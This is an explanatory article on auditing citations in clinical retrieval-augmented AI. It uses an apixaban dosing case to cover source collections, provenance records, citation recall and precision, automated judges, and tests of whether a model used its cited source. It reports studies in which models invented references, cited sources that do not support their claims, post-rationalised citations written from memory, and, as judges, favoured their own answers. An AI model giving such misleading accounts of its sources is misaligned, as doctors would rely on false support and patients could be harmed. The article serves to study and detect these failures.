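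Every version of Perplexity did worse on patient cases than on factual questions, with or without the limit, and a request for a recommendation is nearly always a patient case. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* found the same pattern and reported that systems with retrieval still gave some potentially harmful answers.

A short list of trusted sites can also hide a disagreement. If the hospital included only cardiology guidelines, the search would miss the *Kidney360* editorial and its doubts about apixaban in advanced kidney disease. For a woman with a heart condition and advanced kidney disease, the list should include cardiology and nephrology sources and the drug labels.

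Alu and Oluwadare propose a collection in which every item lists its authors, date, version and a grade for the strength of its evidence. Curators would flag studies that leave out parts of the population, and the system would log every update so an auditor could reconstruct what the collection held on a given day. In their example, a doctor asks about fluids for a patient with suspected sepsis. The screen shows the recommended volume, the guideline it comes from, and a note that this is a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence. With only a link, the doctor would have to open the guideline to learn how good the evidence was. Alu and Oluwadare admit that maintaining such a collection would be a huge task, which would include buying licences, adding new evidence and reconciling conflicting guidelines.

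### Splitting, ranking and pointing

Guidelines and labels are long, so the software usually cuts them into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and searches those. Cutting in the wrong place can change the advice. For example, the apixaban label's general dose rule and its rule for severe kidney impairment may end up in different passages. If the search returns only the general rule, the model may find that a 79-year-old woman meets just one criterion for a lower dose, her creatinine, and recommend 5 mg. That dose could be twice what the label recommends for her, even if every sentence of the answer matches its citation. Developers can reduce the risk by cutting at section boundaries, letting neighbouring passages overlap, or giving the model the whole section whenever one passage in it matches.

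The software then ranks the passages against the query. Keyword ranking scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Semantic ranking turns the query and the passage into lists of numbers and compares those, so a passage can score well without sharing any words. Wang and colleagues tested both for finding a citation for a finished statement. Keyword ranking gave a citation recall of 78 per cent and semantic ranking 66 per cent. Merging the two lists gave 76 per cent. A keyword search followed by semantic ranking of its results did best, but it beat keyword ranking alone by less than half a percentage point.

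One of their examples shows why exact words matter. For a statement about chlorotoxin, semantic ranking returned a document about calitoxin, another toxin, which didn't support the claim. A semantic search could similarly confuse apixaban with close relatives such as rivaroxaban and edoxaban, which have different dose rules.

Keyword search fails when the doctor and the document use different words, or use the same abbreviation for different things. A search for "high blood pressure" can miss a guideline on hypertension, and "MS" may mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Alu and Oluwadare would therefore translate the question into standard medical terms first, run both kinds of search, and use only passages that score above a high relevance threshold. If none does, the product should tell the doctor that it found no adequate source, rather than give an answer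 from the model's memory in the same format as a sourced one.

A further check can improve the list. When Wang and colleagues had a language model choose among the documents found for each statement, citation precision, the share of citations that back at least part of their statement, rose from 48 to 61 per cent, while recall stayed the same. A smaller and cheaper medical classifier reached 55 per cent precision. Alu and Oluwadare write that their design makes every assertion "supported by a known source", but they also include a final check of this kind because, they concede, retrieval systems sometimes attach the wrong citation.

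Finally, the developer decides how much text a citation points to. A link to a whole document is easy to produce, but the doctor must then find the relevant line in a label that may run to dozens of pages. The doctor can check a link to a single sentence in seconds but may miss a condition stated two lines earlier. For example, a sentence giving the apixaban dose as 2.5 mg means little without the criteria above it. A sensible compromise is for the link to open the surrounding passage, with the relevant sentence highlighted and the full document one click away.

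If one reference follows a paragraph of four claims, the doctor can't tell which claims it supports. A citation after each statement avoids this, as long as each statement makes only one claim.

### The record to keep with each answer

Web pages change, hospitals replace guidelines and vendors update models. If someone wants to review the apixaban answer six months later, the links alone may lead to different text from the text the model received. The software should therefore store a provenance record with each answer, containing:

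- the exact version of the model and of its standing instructions
- the search query that the software ran, which may differ from the doctor's question
- every passage retrieved, whether or not the answer cited it, as a copy of the text with the document's version and date
- the patient data that the model received, with the source and date of each value
- the data that the question required but the model didn't receive
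- the time of the answer

Two published proposals each cover part of this list. The log that Alu and Oluwadare describe also identifies the user and session, and it stores the particular sentences behind each claim. It has no field for the model version or for missing data. It holds patient data only as hashes, short codes computed from the original values. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a stored value hasn't changed, but can't read a creatinine result from it, so the hospital must also keep the original value.

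Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, discuss chatbots that combine what a person types with data from watches, home monitors and health records, and whose advice the person then brings to a doctor. They ask developers to disclose the model and its version, the sources of the data, the dates the data cover, and which values were measured and which the system inferred. For example, a chatbot might tell a patient that her blood pressure control has worsened and that she needs stronger treatment. Her doctor needs to know whether this rests on a validated home monitor, a watch's estimate, numbers typed in by hand or a trend inferred from incomplete readings. If the doctor can't find out, Xie and colleagues advise treating the output as patient-reported and checking it against the medical record. They call their standard aspirational,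 since many consumer products are unlikely to meet it soon.

The difference between measured and inferred data also matters for the 79-year-old woman. A laboratory measures her creatinine, but software calculates her creatinine clearance from that result and her age, sex and weight.

### A record for the woman of 79

The table gives a record for her case, with invented details. The last column shows where each item would go in HL7's draft guide on AI transparency. The guide builds on FHIR, HL7's format for exchanging health records. FHIR already has a form called Provenance for recording how a piece of data came about. In this form, the "target" is the data produced, the "agents" are the people and systems involved, and the "entities" are the inputs.

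| Item | Entry | Place in HL7's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | No. 2041: "Apixaban caused fewer strokes and less major bleeding than warfarin [1]. The dose depends on her creatinine clearance and weight, which are missing [2]." | Target |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:42 | Time of the activity |
| Model | Example Model 4.2, build of 1 August 2026 | Agent, with a linked description of the AI system |
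| Standing instructions | Version 17, full text stored | Entity (prompt document) |
| Doctor's question | "Which blood thinner, and what dose?" | Entity (prompt document) |
| Search query | "apixaban atrial fibrillation severe renal impairment dose" | No field of its own |
| Passage 1, cited | ARISTOTLE trial report, 2011, abstract; text stored | Entity, as a document |
| Passage 2, cited | Apixaban label, revision of March 2026, both dose rules; text stored | Entity, as a document |
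| Passage 3, not cited | *Kidney360* editorial, opening paragraph; text stored | Entity, as a document |
| Patient data used | Female, 79; atrial fibrillation; severe kidney disease; creatinine 2.1 mg/dL, measured 2 September 2026 | Entities (links to the health record) |
| Data missing | Weight; creatinine clearance, which the software could not calculate without it | No field of its own |
| Human review | None yet | Agent, once someone has reviewed it |

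The missing weight decides her dose. The usual formula for a woman's creatinine clearance, known as Cockcroft–Gault, is

(140 − age) × weight in kg × 0.85 ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

With her age and creatinine, this comes to about 0.34 times her weight. If she weighs between roughly 44 and 87 kg, her clearance is in the range where the label recommends 2.5 mg. If she is heavier, the general rule applies and gives 5 mg. If she is lighter, the label doesn't recommend the drug at all.

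The hospital can also use the record to find every answer that cited a particular source. If the manufacturer revises the label, a pharmacist can find every stored answer that cites the March revision. Because the record lists passage 3, a reviewer can also see that the system found a reason for caution that the answer left out.

### How far the HL7 guide goes

Most of these items have a place in the draft, but HL7 doesn't require a system to fill them in. HL7's *StructureDefinition AI Provenance*, the template for the record in the trial version, requires four things: a link to the output, the time of recording, a code giving AI as the reason, and the AI system involved. The inputs are optional, so a valid record could contain no prompt, document or facts about the patient.

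The search query and the missing data fit least well. A developer could store the query in an attached document, but other hospitals' software wouldn't look for it there. An earlier draft described workflows in which a model calls tools such as web searches as "complex to capture" and suggested attaching a process diagram. To find missing data, a reviewer would have to compare the recorded inputs with what the question required. A pharmacist who knows the apixaban label can do this, but software can't easily do it across thousands of answers.

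The guide isn't final. HL7's *Package Versions* (2025) lists a December 2025 version for balloting, HL7's formal round of comment and voting. In its working draft, HL7 has since made the AI label compulsory, removed some experimental codes and added a way to record how certain an AI inference is. That addition could provide part of what Xie and colleagues want, although a doctor can't tell from a certainty score whether anyone measured the value.

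The guide also covers only data in the FHIR format, and it relies on the system that produced the data to record that AI was involved. If the doctor reads the apixaban answer in a separate chat window, then types the prescription herself, the prescription may carry no label or provenance. A hospital that wants a record of such answers has to require the chat vendor to keep one and provide it on request.

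## Checking that a cited source supports the statement

A stored record shows a reviewer the text that the model received, but someone still has to compare that text with the answer. A working link shows only that the source exists. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the specific claim and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do.

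### Checking one answer by hand

A reviewer can check an answer in five steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
2. Confirm that each cited source exists and that the link leads to it.
3. Find the passage in the source that deals with the claim.
4. Judge whether the passage supports all of the claim, part of it or none of it.
5. Look for evidence against the claim, a retraction of the source, or a newer edition of the guideline or label.

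The first step is to split the sentence into separate claims, because the source may support only some of them. "Apixaban prevents more strokes than warfarin and is safe in severe kidney disease" makes two claims, and the ARISTOTLE abstract supports only the one about strokes. A reviewer who checks the sentence as a whole may see that match and miss the unsupported claim about kidney disease.

At the second step, it helps to record what kind of fault a reference has. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* gives a reference two points if it matches the entry in PubMed, the main public index of medical papers. A real article with a wrong year or author gets one point, and a reference that nobody can verify gets none. *Prompt matters*, a test of chatbots on a urological condition, also lists faulty references whose claims have support, because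 the link leads to a different source from the one named but the linked source contains the information. Some references are too vague to check. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 citations named a guideline without the details needed to identify the document.

For the third step, the reviewer should copy out the exact words that support the claim. If no sentence seems worth copying, the source probably doesn't support the claim. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) requires the same of its AI checkers, which must copy one unbroken passage, character for character, and must not weaken or strengthen the claim to make it fit.

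Judging whether a source supports a statement takes some medical knowledge. The reviewer checks that the two match on the drug, the alternative, the outcome and the strength of the wording, since "may reduce" doesn't support "reduces". Whether the study's patients resemble the one being treated is a separate check. Wang and colleagues give the example "Cardiac injury is common in critical cases of COVID-19". A paper that reports only raised troponin levels supports this claim, but the reviewer has to know that troponin in the blood is a sign of heart damage.

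The stored copy is the right text for the third and fourth steps but not for the fifth, because it can't show that the journal retracted the article a month later. The reviewer needs the live PubMed entry for that step, which marks retracted articles, and the current label or guideline from the issuing body.

A doctor between appointments won't do all these checks for eight claims. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) has evaluators pick one factual claim from each answer, try to verify it in PubMed, and record the result and how many seconds it took. For a doctor, the claim to pick is the one that would change the prescription, which for the 79-year-old woman is the dose.

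### Citation recall and precision

A hospital that wants to compare two products, or two versions of one product, needs a score. The usual pair is citation recall and citation precision. Wang and colleagues build both on a judge, human or automated, who compares a statement s with a text c and returns one of three values: Attr(s, c) is 1 if the text fully supports the statement, 0.5 if it supports part of it, and 0 if it supports none of it. For a statement with citations c₁ to cₙ:

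- Recall(s) = 1 if Attr(s, c₁ to cₙ read together) = 1, and otherwise 0
- Precision(cᵢ) = 1 if Attr(s, cᵢ) > 0, and otherwise 0

Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources, taken together, fully support. A statement with only partial support doesn't count, but if two papers each support a different half of a statement, it counts as fully supported. Citation precision is more lenient. It is the share of citations that at least partly support their statement.

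Suppose the model gives the doctor an answer with eight statements and ten citations. A pharmacist checks them against the ARISTOTLE abstract ("trial"), the apixaban label, the *Kidney360* editorial and the meta-analysis of apixaban doses. The answer is made up for this example.

| Statement | Citations that support it | Citations that don't | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban prevented more strokes than warfarin. | Trial | | Full |
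| It caused less major bleeding. | Trial | | Full |
| The usual dose is 5 mg twice daily. | Label | | Full |
| Patients who meet two of three criteria take 2.5 mg. | Label | Trial | Full |
| Patients with atrial fibrillation and severe kidney disease have a high risk of both stroke and bleeding. | Meta-analysis | Trial | Full |
| Benefits and risks are most uncertain in the worst kidney disease. | Editorial | | Full |
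| Her creatinine is above the label's threshold, so she should take 2.5 mg. | Label (in part) | | Partial |
| She will not need further kidney tests. | | Trial | None |

Seven of the ten citations support their statement at least in part, so precision is 70 per cent. Six of the eight statements have full support, so recall is 6 ÷ 8, or 75 per cent. Some evaluators would give the seventh statement half a point, which makes recall (6 + 0.5) ÷ 8, or 81 per cent. Both methods are defensible, but a vendor that quotes 81 per cent has used the easier one. The choice can matter a great deal in medicine, where partial support is common. Wang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which 62 per cent of claims had only partial support from the evidence.

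The score also depends on how the pharmacist splits the text. The seventh statement makes two claims, one about the threshold and one about the dose, and the label supports only the first. If the pharmacist counts them separately, recall becomes 7 out of 9 (78 per cent) and precision 7 out of 11 (64 per cent), although the answer hasn't changed. Leaving out statements that have no citation would also raise recall. Two products' scores are comparable only if the same people, or the same software, applied the same rules to both.

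Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here recall is 75 per cent and F₁ is 0.72. F₁ is convenient for ranking systems but not much use to a doctor. All three scores count the eight statements equally, even though the two that failed set the woman's dose and her follow-up.

### What researchers have measured

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, the automated pipeline that produced the best-known measurements of whether cited sources support a model's statements. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, the software generates questions like those people post on medical forums, collects each model's answers and sources, splits the answers into statements, and checks every statement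 against the sources given. Wu and colleagues ran seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statement and source. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

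The percentage of statements that are supported is easy to confuse with the percentage of responses that are fully supported. The two can differ widely because a single unsupported statement fails the whole response. If each statement had a 95 per cent chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with ten statements would be fully supported about 60 per cent of the time. A vendor could therefore describe the same system as 95 per cent or 60 per cent supported.

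Developers have replaced all the leading models of early 2025, so these numbers are weak evidence of how current products perform. Later studies use newer models, but each measures something slightly different.

*Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated invented references from real ones that don't support the claim. The team put 40 medical questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and asked for citations in seven formats: five ordinary reference styles, bare PubMed numbers, and bare DOIs, the permanent codes publishers give articles. A reference counted as invented if PubMed's matching tool couldn't find it. For the rest, Med-V1, a small model the team had trained for the purpose, judged whether the article's title and abstract supported the claim.

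In the ordinary styles, between 45 and 83 per cent of references led to an article. When they did, the article failed to support the claim 45 to 53 per cent of the time for GPT-5 and 43 to 56 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-5 made many more claims than GPT-4o, at much the same error rate. The two failures compound, so if 70 per cent of references are real and half of those support their claim, only 35 per cent of all references are both real and support their claim.

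Checking that a source exists does not show that it supports the claim. When the models cited bare PubMed numbers, every number led to a real article, but 86 per cent of GPT-5's articles and 96 per cent of GPT-4o's did not support the claim. PubMed numbers its entries in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to an entry. For example, GPT-5 cited a number for a claim about emollients (skin moisturisers) that led to a paper on laparoscopic imaging.

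Both of Jin's rates may be somewhat too harsh. A real guideline or book that PubMed doesn't index would count as invented, and support that appears only in the body of an article would count as missing.

*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a document supports a model's explanations when the model has been given that document. Three models received the reports of 97 randomised trials and answered a standard set of questions about each trial's risk of bias, explaining every answer. Software then searched the same report for the five passages closest to each explanation. GPT-5 judged whether those passages supported the explanation, contradicted it or didn't contain it, or whether the matter was out of scope, and it had to quote the passage.

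The judge found support for only 60 to 65 per cent of the models' claims. For GPT-5, the best of the three, the figure was 64 per cent. Yet when the researchers reduced the overall ratings to two categories, GPT-5's verdict matched the human reviewers' for every trial, even though the judge often couldn't find its reasons in the trials. Part of the shortfall was due to the search, however. Support fell when the judge received one or three passages instead of five, so it might have risen further with ten.

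The most recent figures are for Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench in September 2026 and got a summary for 96 per cent of them. A cited page supported an estimated 57 per cent of the cited statements. In one case, Google advised the parent of a child with a bumped head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

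That 57 per cent covers only the statements that the researchers could score, about 12,000 of the 24,000 in the summaries. Another 21 per cent of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Of the summaries on questions that the researchers classed as high-risk, 18 per cent cited no sources, compared with 6 per cent of those on low-risk questions.

For products built for clinicians, there is much less published evidence on whether cited sources support the statements. In the study of hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis, two reviewers checked whether the references existed. They could verify all 47 from OpenEvidence, but classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated. Nobody appears to have published the share of OpenEvidence's statements that its sources support.

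The nearest thing to such a check is a survey of doctors' preferences. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US doctors compare pairs of unlabelled answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenEvidence did best on all five criteria, and its largest lead was on source quality, where its wins exceeded its losses by 39 percentage points. But the doctors in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations. A second group saw the answers with citations and gave similar ratings. The median time for a rating was about two minutes, which is hardly enough to open the sources behind two answers. Doctors who rated the same pair agreed on verifiability little more than chance would predict. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys.

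However, other evidence on general quality favours general models. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarises a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper in which general models outperformed OpenEvidence on exam questions, HealthBench and real clinical queries. A hospital that needs a support rate for its own product will probably have to measure it.

### Automated judges and their errors

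Most of these studies used a model to decide whether a source supports a statement, because 58,000 pairs of statements and sources are too many for any team of doctors to read. The results are only as accurate as the model's decisions, so researchers check those decisions on a sample that people have also labelled.

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which the judge and people agree, but a useless judge can score well on it. If 90 per cent of a product's citations are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with the doctors 90 per cent of the time and never catches an error. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the judge that approves everything scores 0.

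Wang and colleagues measured how well eight models agreed with doctors on whether citations fully supported a statement. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.41, and the best model, a small open one from Mistral, reached 0.62. Three models specialised in medicine showed poor to moderate agreement, at 0.18 to 0.45. The doctors' agreement with one another was 0.83. When the question was whether a single citation gave full, partial or no support, the doctors' agreement fell to 0.66, and the best model reached 0.54.

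Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Jin and colleagues had three annotators with biomedical training each rate 100 pairs on a five-point scale. Their individual ratings matched the consensus they later reached in 54, 57 and 69 cases. Merging the scale into support, neutral and contradiction raised the number of matches to between 73 and 78. A hospital that does its own audit will get more consistent results with three levels than with five.

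Stanford HAI reports that SourceCheckup's judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is reassuring, but the comparison favours the judge because a consensus reduces the effect of individual errors, whereas agreement between two doctors is affected by the errors of both. It would be fairer to compare the judge, and each doctor in turn, with the consensus of the remaining doctors.

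If a hospital knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can correct the overall rate. The arithmetic is the same as for an imperfect medical test. Let p be the true share of bad citations, meaning those that don't support their statement. The judge flags most of the bad ones and, by mistake, some of the good ones:

flagged share = catch rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

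p = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 20 per cent of citations. On a labelled sample it caught 85 per cent of the bad citations and cleared 90 per cent of the good ones, so its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. Then p = (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10), which is about 13 per cent. For 1,000 citations, the numbers work out like this:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
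|---|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 113 | 20 | 133 |
| Good citations | 87 | 780 | 867 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The correction fixes the total but leaves the individual verdicts unchanged. Software that deleted all 200 flagged citations would remove 87 good ones. It would also leave 20 bad ones on the screen, implying that they had passed the check.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The true share of bad citations is about 19 per cent if the judge clears 95 per cent of good ones, but 7 per cent if it clears 85 per cent. A small test can't measure the judge's accuracy precisely. In a random sample of 100 citations with 13 bad ones, a catch rate of 85 per cent means the judge caught 11, and one more miss would lower the rate by eight points. If the formula gives a negative answer, the false-alarm rate doesn't fit the citations under audit, perhaps because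 it comes from a test on a different product.

A hospital can avoid the formula by having a pharmacist recheck separate random samples of the flagged and cleared citations. If 57 per cent of the flagged sample and 2.5 per cent of the cleared sample are bad, the true rate is 0.20 × 57 + 0.80 × 2.5, or about 13 per cent again. The flagged sample also shows how often a flag is correct.

The Google study used an open model called HallOumi as its judge. HallOumi agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements, for a kappa of 0.61. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders found support and HallOumi did not. Agnoli and colleagues therefore treat HallOumi's raw support rates as lower bounds and also report a corrected rate of 57 per cent. The correction is based on those 100 statements, and the coders had no clinical training.

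When errors are rare, most of the statements a checker flags are false alarms. Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1 on 57,000 cited statements from clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025, and it flagged about 5 per cent as contradicted by their source. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the flags and confirmed 32. Some of the others were model errors, and some involved badly worded claims or sources whose abstracts didn't contain enough information to decide. The flags are useful as a shortlist for experts to review, but treating one as a verdict on a guideline would usually have been wrong.

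The choice of judge can change the result even when the answers stay the same. Liang and colleagues found lower support on most topics when they used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of GPT-5, because GPT-3.5 classed many more claims as out of scope. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested in that study, which is best avoided. When Feng and colleagues had models repeat the doctors' comparisons, GPT-5.5 markedly favored its own answers. The models generally agreed with the doctors on the best system but ranked the others quite differently, and pooling the models' votes didn't help.

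### How a supported statement can mislead

An answer can match its sources perfectly and still give bad advice. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade each Google summary against criteria that physicians had written for the question. They found that a summary's accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported its statements. Bad advice can come from the sources themselves or from the choice of which sources to include.

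A source may support the statement and still be weak evidence for it. The bias assessment that Liang and colleagues used covers five places where a randomised trial can go wrong: the allocation of patients to treatments, departures from the planned treatment, missing results, the way researchers measured the outcome, and the choice of which results to report. If a trial lost a third of its patients before the end, its abstract may still report that the drug worked, and a judge that reads the abstract will mark "the drug worked" as fully supported. Jin and colleagues list as a limitation that their model doesn't assess study design or risk of bias. The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of page cited. Compared with ordinary search results, Google's summaries drew more on commercial health publishers and less on academic and government sites, and the pages they cited scored lower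 on four of six credibility criteria.

Guidelines can misreport the studies they cite. Jin and colleagues confirmed one such error, about exercise before knee replacement. The guideline states that the exercise improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery and cites a small randomised trial, but the trial found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks. If a model repeated this claim and linked to the guideline, the claim would be rated as fully supported, and only a reviewer who followed the guideline's own reference would notice the error. A claim that decides a treatment is worth checking against the original study.

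Several citations can also amount to one piece of evidence. A large trial produces a main report, then analyses of particular groups of patients, and later appears in reviews and meta-analyses. An answer that cites the ARISTOTLE report, a secondary analysis of ARISTOTLE and a review that relies on the trial has three references but draws on only one trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* reports that automated checkers also give too much credit to repeated evidence from the same trial, even when they recognise the connection. A reviewer should count trials rather than references, and can usually identify a trial by the registration number that appears in every paper about it.

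Selective citation, where the answer cites the studies on one side of a question and leaves out the others, is the hardest fault to see. Suppose five trials of similar quality have tested a drug in patients with failing kidneys, and two found a benefit while three found none. An answer that says "trials have shown a benefit" and cites the two has recall and precision of 100 per cent. The omission may be unintentional. The search may have ranked the two positive trials higher, or the software may have looked for support only after the model had written the sentence.

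Checking the cited sources cannot reveal what an answer leaves out, so a reviewer needs a separate standard for a complete answer. HealthBench provides one in its physicians' criteria, which list the steps, caveats and warning signs that a good response should include. Google's summaries earned 54 per cent of the available points for accuracy but only 22 per cent for completeness.

A doctor without such a list can still look at what the system retrieved but didn't cite, such as the *Kidney360* editorial in the stored record for the woman of 79. The doctor can also search for the opposite of the claim, for instance "apixaban bleeding advanced kidney disease", to see whether anything substantial turns up. A third option is to find a recent systematic review, because reviewers search for all the trials and explain which ones they excluded. If the review includes three trials that the answer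 doesn't mention, the doctor should read those before relying on the two it does mention.

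## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

A cited source may have had no effect on the answer even if the citation passes every check for support, because the model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that fits. If a journal retracts a paper on apixaban in kidney failure and the hospital deletes the paper from its collection, a model that works this way will probably give the same advice and cite something else.

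A model can write a statement from memory and then cite a document that seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). They call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. Their example is "The capital of Germany is Berlin", which any model can write unaided. If one retrieved document contains that fact and another only praises Berlin's nightlife, a model that post-rationalises might cite either, because both contain the word "Berlin". A citation of the first document looks the same whether or not the model used it.

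A model can easily cite a passage it didn't use, because it usually writes the sentence before picking the passage number. Nothing in that procedure ensures that the number shows where the sentence came from, and the model may pick a passage just because it shares a few words with the sentence.

### An experiment with planted phrases

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents with citations. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answerable from Wikipedia, and five retrieved passages for each question. From each answer they took a short cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They added the phrase to a different document, without factual context, and asked the question again. A model that cites documents for their content should ignore the added phrase.

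The researchers counted citations only in the 63 to 70 per cent of new answers that repeated the original phrase. When they had planted the phrase in a random document, the model cited that document in 12 per cent of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57 per cent for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent for documents it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57 per cent of citations, which overstates what the experiment shows. The figure measures how often the model cited documents containing a planted phrase, and ordinary citations involve no planted phrases. The model might also have cited some of the relevant documents without the phrase. The test covered only one model, on general-knowledge questions that it could often answer from its weights. A model probably depends more on retrieved text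 for an obscure dose rule.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) reproduces the experiment and adds a control. It also applies the test to three search agents, which are models trained to run their own searches and rewarded when the final answer is correct. That reward does not train a model to cite the passage it relied on. The papers that introduced the agents reported answer quality but not how many citations were faithful.

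### Removing the passage

The direct way to test a citation is to take the source away. With a stored copy of the prompt, a reviewer can do this in four steps:

1. Run the unchanged prompt several times, to see how much the answer varies by itself.
2. Delete the cited passage, leave everything else as it was, and run the prompt the same number of times.
3. Restore the passage, delete an uncited one of similar length, and run the prompt again as a control.
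4. Compare the drug, the dose and the reasons in the three sets of answers.

If the dose changes only when the cited passage is missing, the model used that passage. If it changes just as often in the control runs, the answer is unstable.

Someone with access to the model's probabilities can detect smaller effects. They delete the passage, then compute how likely the model is to write the original sentence without it. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, so it is usually tiny, and researchers take its natural logarithm to turn the product into a sum. If deleting the passage lowers the log-probability by x, the sentence has become eˣ times less likely.

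Suppose the 79-year-old woman weighs 65 kg, so her creatinine clearance is about 22 mL/min. The model writes, "With a clearance of 22 mL/min, she should take 2.5 mg twice daily". The figures below are invented.

| Passage removed | Log-probability of the sentence | Drop | Times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | | |
| ARISTOTLE abstract | −4.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Apixaban label | −7.0 | 3.0 | 20 |

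The sentence depends heavily on the label and hardly at all on the abstract. There is no natural threshold between the two. One option is to count a source as relevant if removing it at least halves the sentence's probability, a drop of about 0.7 in natural log-probability. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this threshold in one of its analyses. However, this test measures the probability of the exact wording. If the model would write "2.5 mg every 12 hours" without the label, the original sentence has become much less likely even though the advice is the same. A reviewer should therefore also read some of the answers the model writes without the source.

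Altering the passage can reveal more than deleting it. In a test copy of the system, the reviewer might change the label's 2.5 mg to 3.5 mg, a dose the label doesn't contain. If the answer becomes 3.5 mg, the model took the number from the passage. If the answer stays at 2.5 mg, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have answered from its weights both times, or it may have used the original passage but rejected the altered dose as implausible. The latter is more likely if its standing instructions favour well-known facts over the documents.

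To predict the effect of a retraction, the reviewer should delete the paper from the whole collection and rerun the search. The search will then return the next-best passage, which may come from a review that repeats the retracted finding. In that case, the retraction would not change the recommendation, even though the model used the paper in the first test.

### When two passages contain the same information

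The removal test can fail completely when sources overlap, as medical sources usually do. Suppose the search returns the apixaban label and a review article that repeats its rule for severe kidney impairment. The software computes the probability of the dose sentence with each combination (again with invented figures):

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Label and review | 90% |
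| Label only | 88% |
| Review only | 88% |
| Neither | 1% |

Removing either passage alone lowers the sentence's log-probability by only 0.02, so the one-at-a-time test suggests that the model used neither. Removing both lowers it by 4.5, which makes the sentence 90 times less likely. The test defines use too narrowly, because it counts a passage as used only if removing it alone makes the sentence much less likely. Here the answer depended on having the label or the review, and either was enough.

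A standard remedy from game theory is the Shapley value, which is the average change a passage makes when the passages enter the prompt one by one, taken over every possible order. The label raises the log-probability by 4.48 if it comes first and by 0.02 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.25. The review has the same value, and the two add up to the full 4.5.

This solution has two drawbacks. First, the software has to run every combination of passages, which means 32 runs for five passages and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore describes the exact calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. Second, copies of a passage share the credit, so each gets less as the number of copies grows. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) presents this as an advantage,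 since it gives publishers a reason to write something new. For an auditor it is a nuisance, because ten copies of the decisive dose rule would each get a low score.

*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids most of the computation and accounts for overlap between sources. But it has a second model score how well each source supports each key point of the answer. It divides credit among the sources based on those scores, which don't show whether the model that wrote the answer used the sources.

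A simpler precaution for a hospital is to group the passages before deleting any. A pharmacist can put all the passages that repeat the drug label in one group and all those that report the ARISTOTLE trial in another, then delete one group at a time.

### ContextCite

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed at MIT, estimates the effect of every sentence in the prompt without deleting them one by one. They call the task context attribution and state explicitly that they are after use, not support. The method works as follows:

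1. Split the retrieved text into d sources, usually single sentences.
2. Draw a random subset by keeping or dropping each source with equal chance, and record the choice as a list v of ones and zeros.
3. Compute f(v), the probability that the model would write the original statement if it received only that subset.
4. Convert the probability to a scale without limits, g(v) = log(f(v) ÷ (1 − f(v))).
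5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 32 times.
6. Fit a linear formula, g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, that predicts these scores from the ones and zeros.

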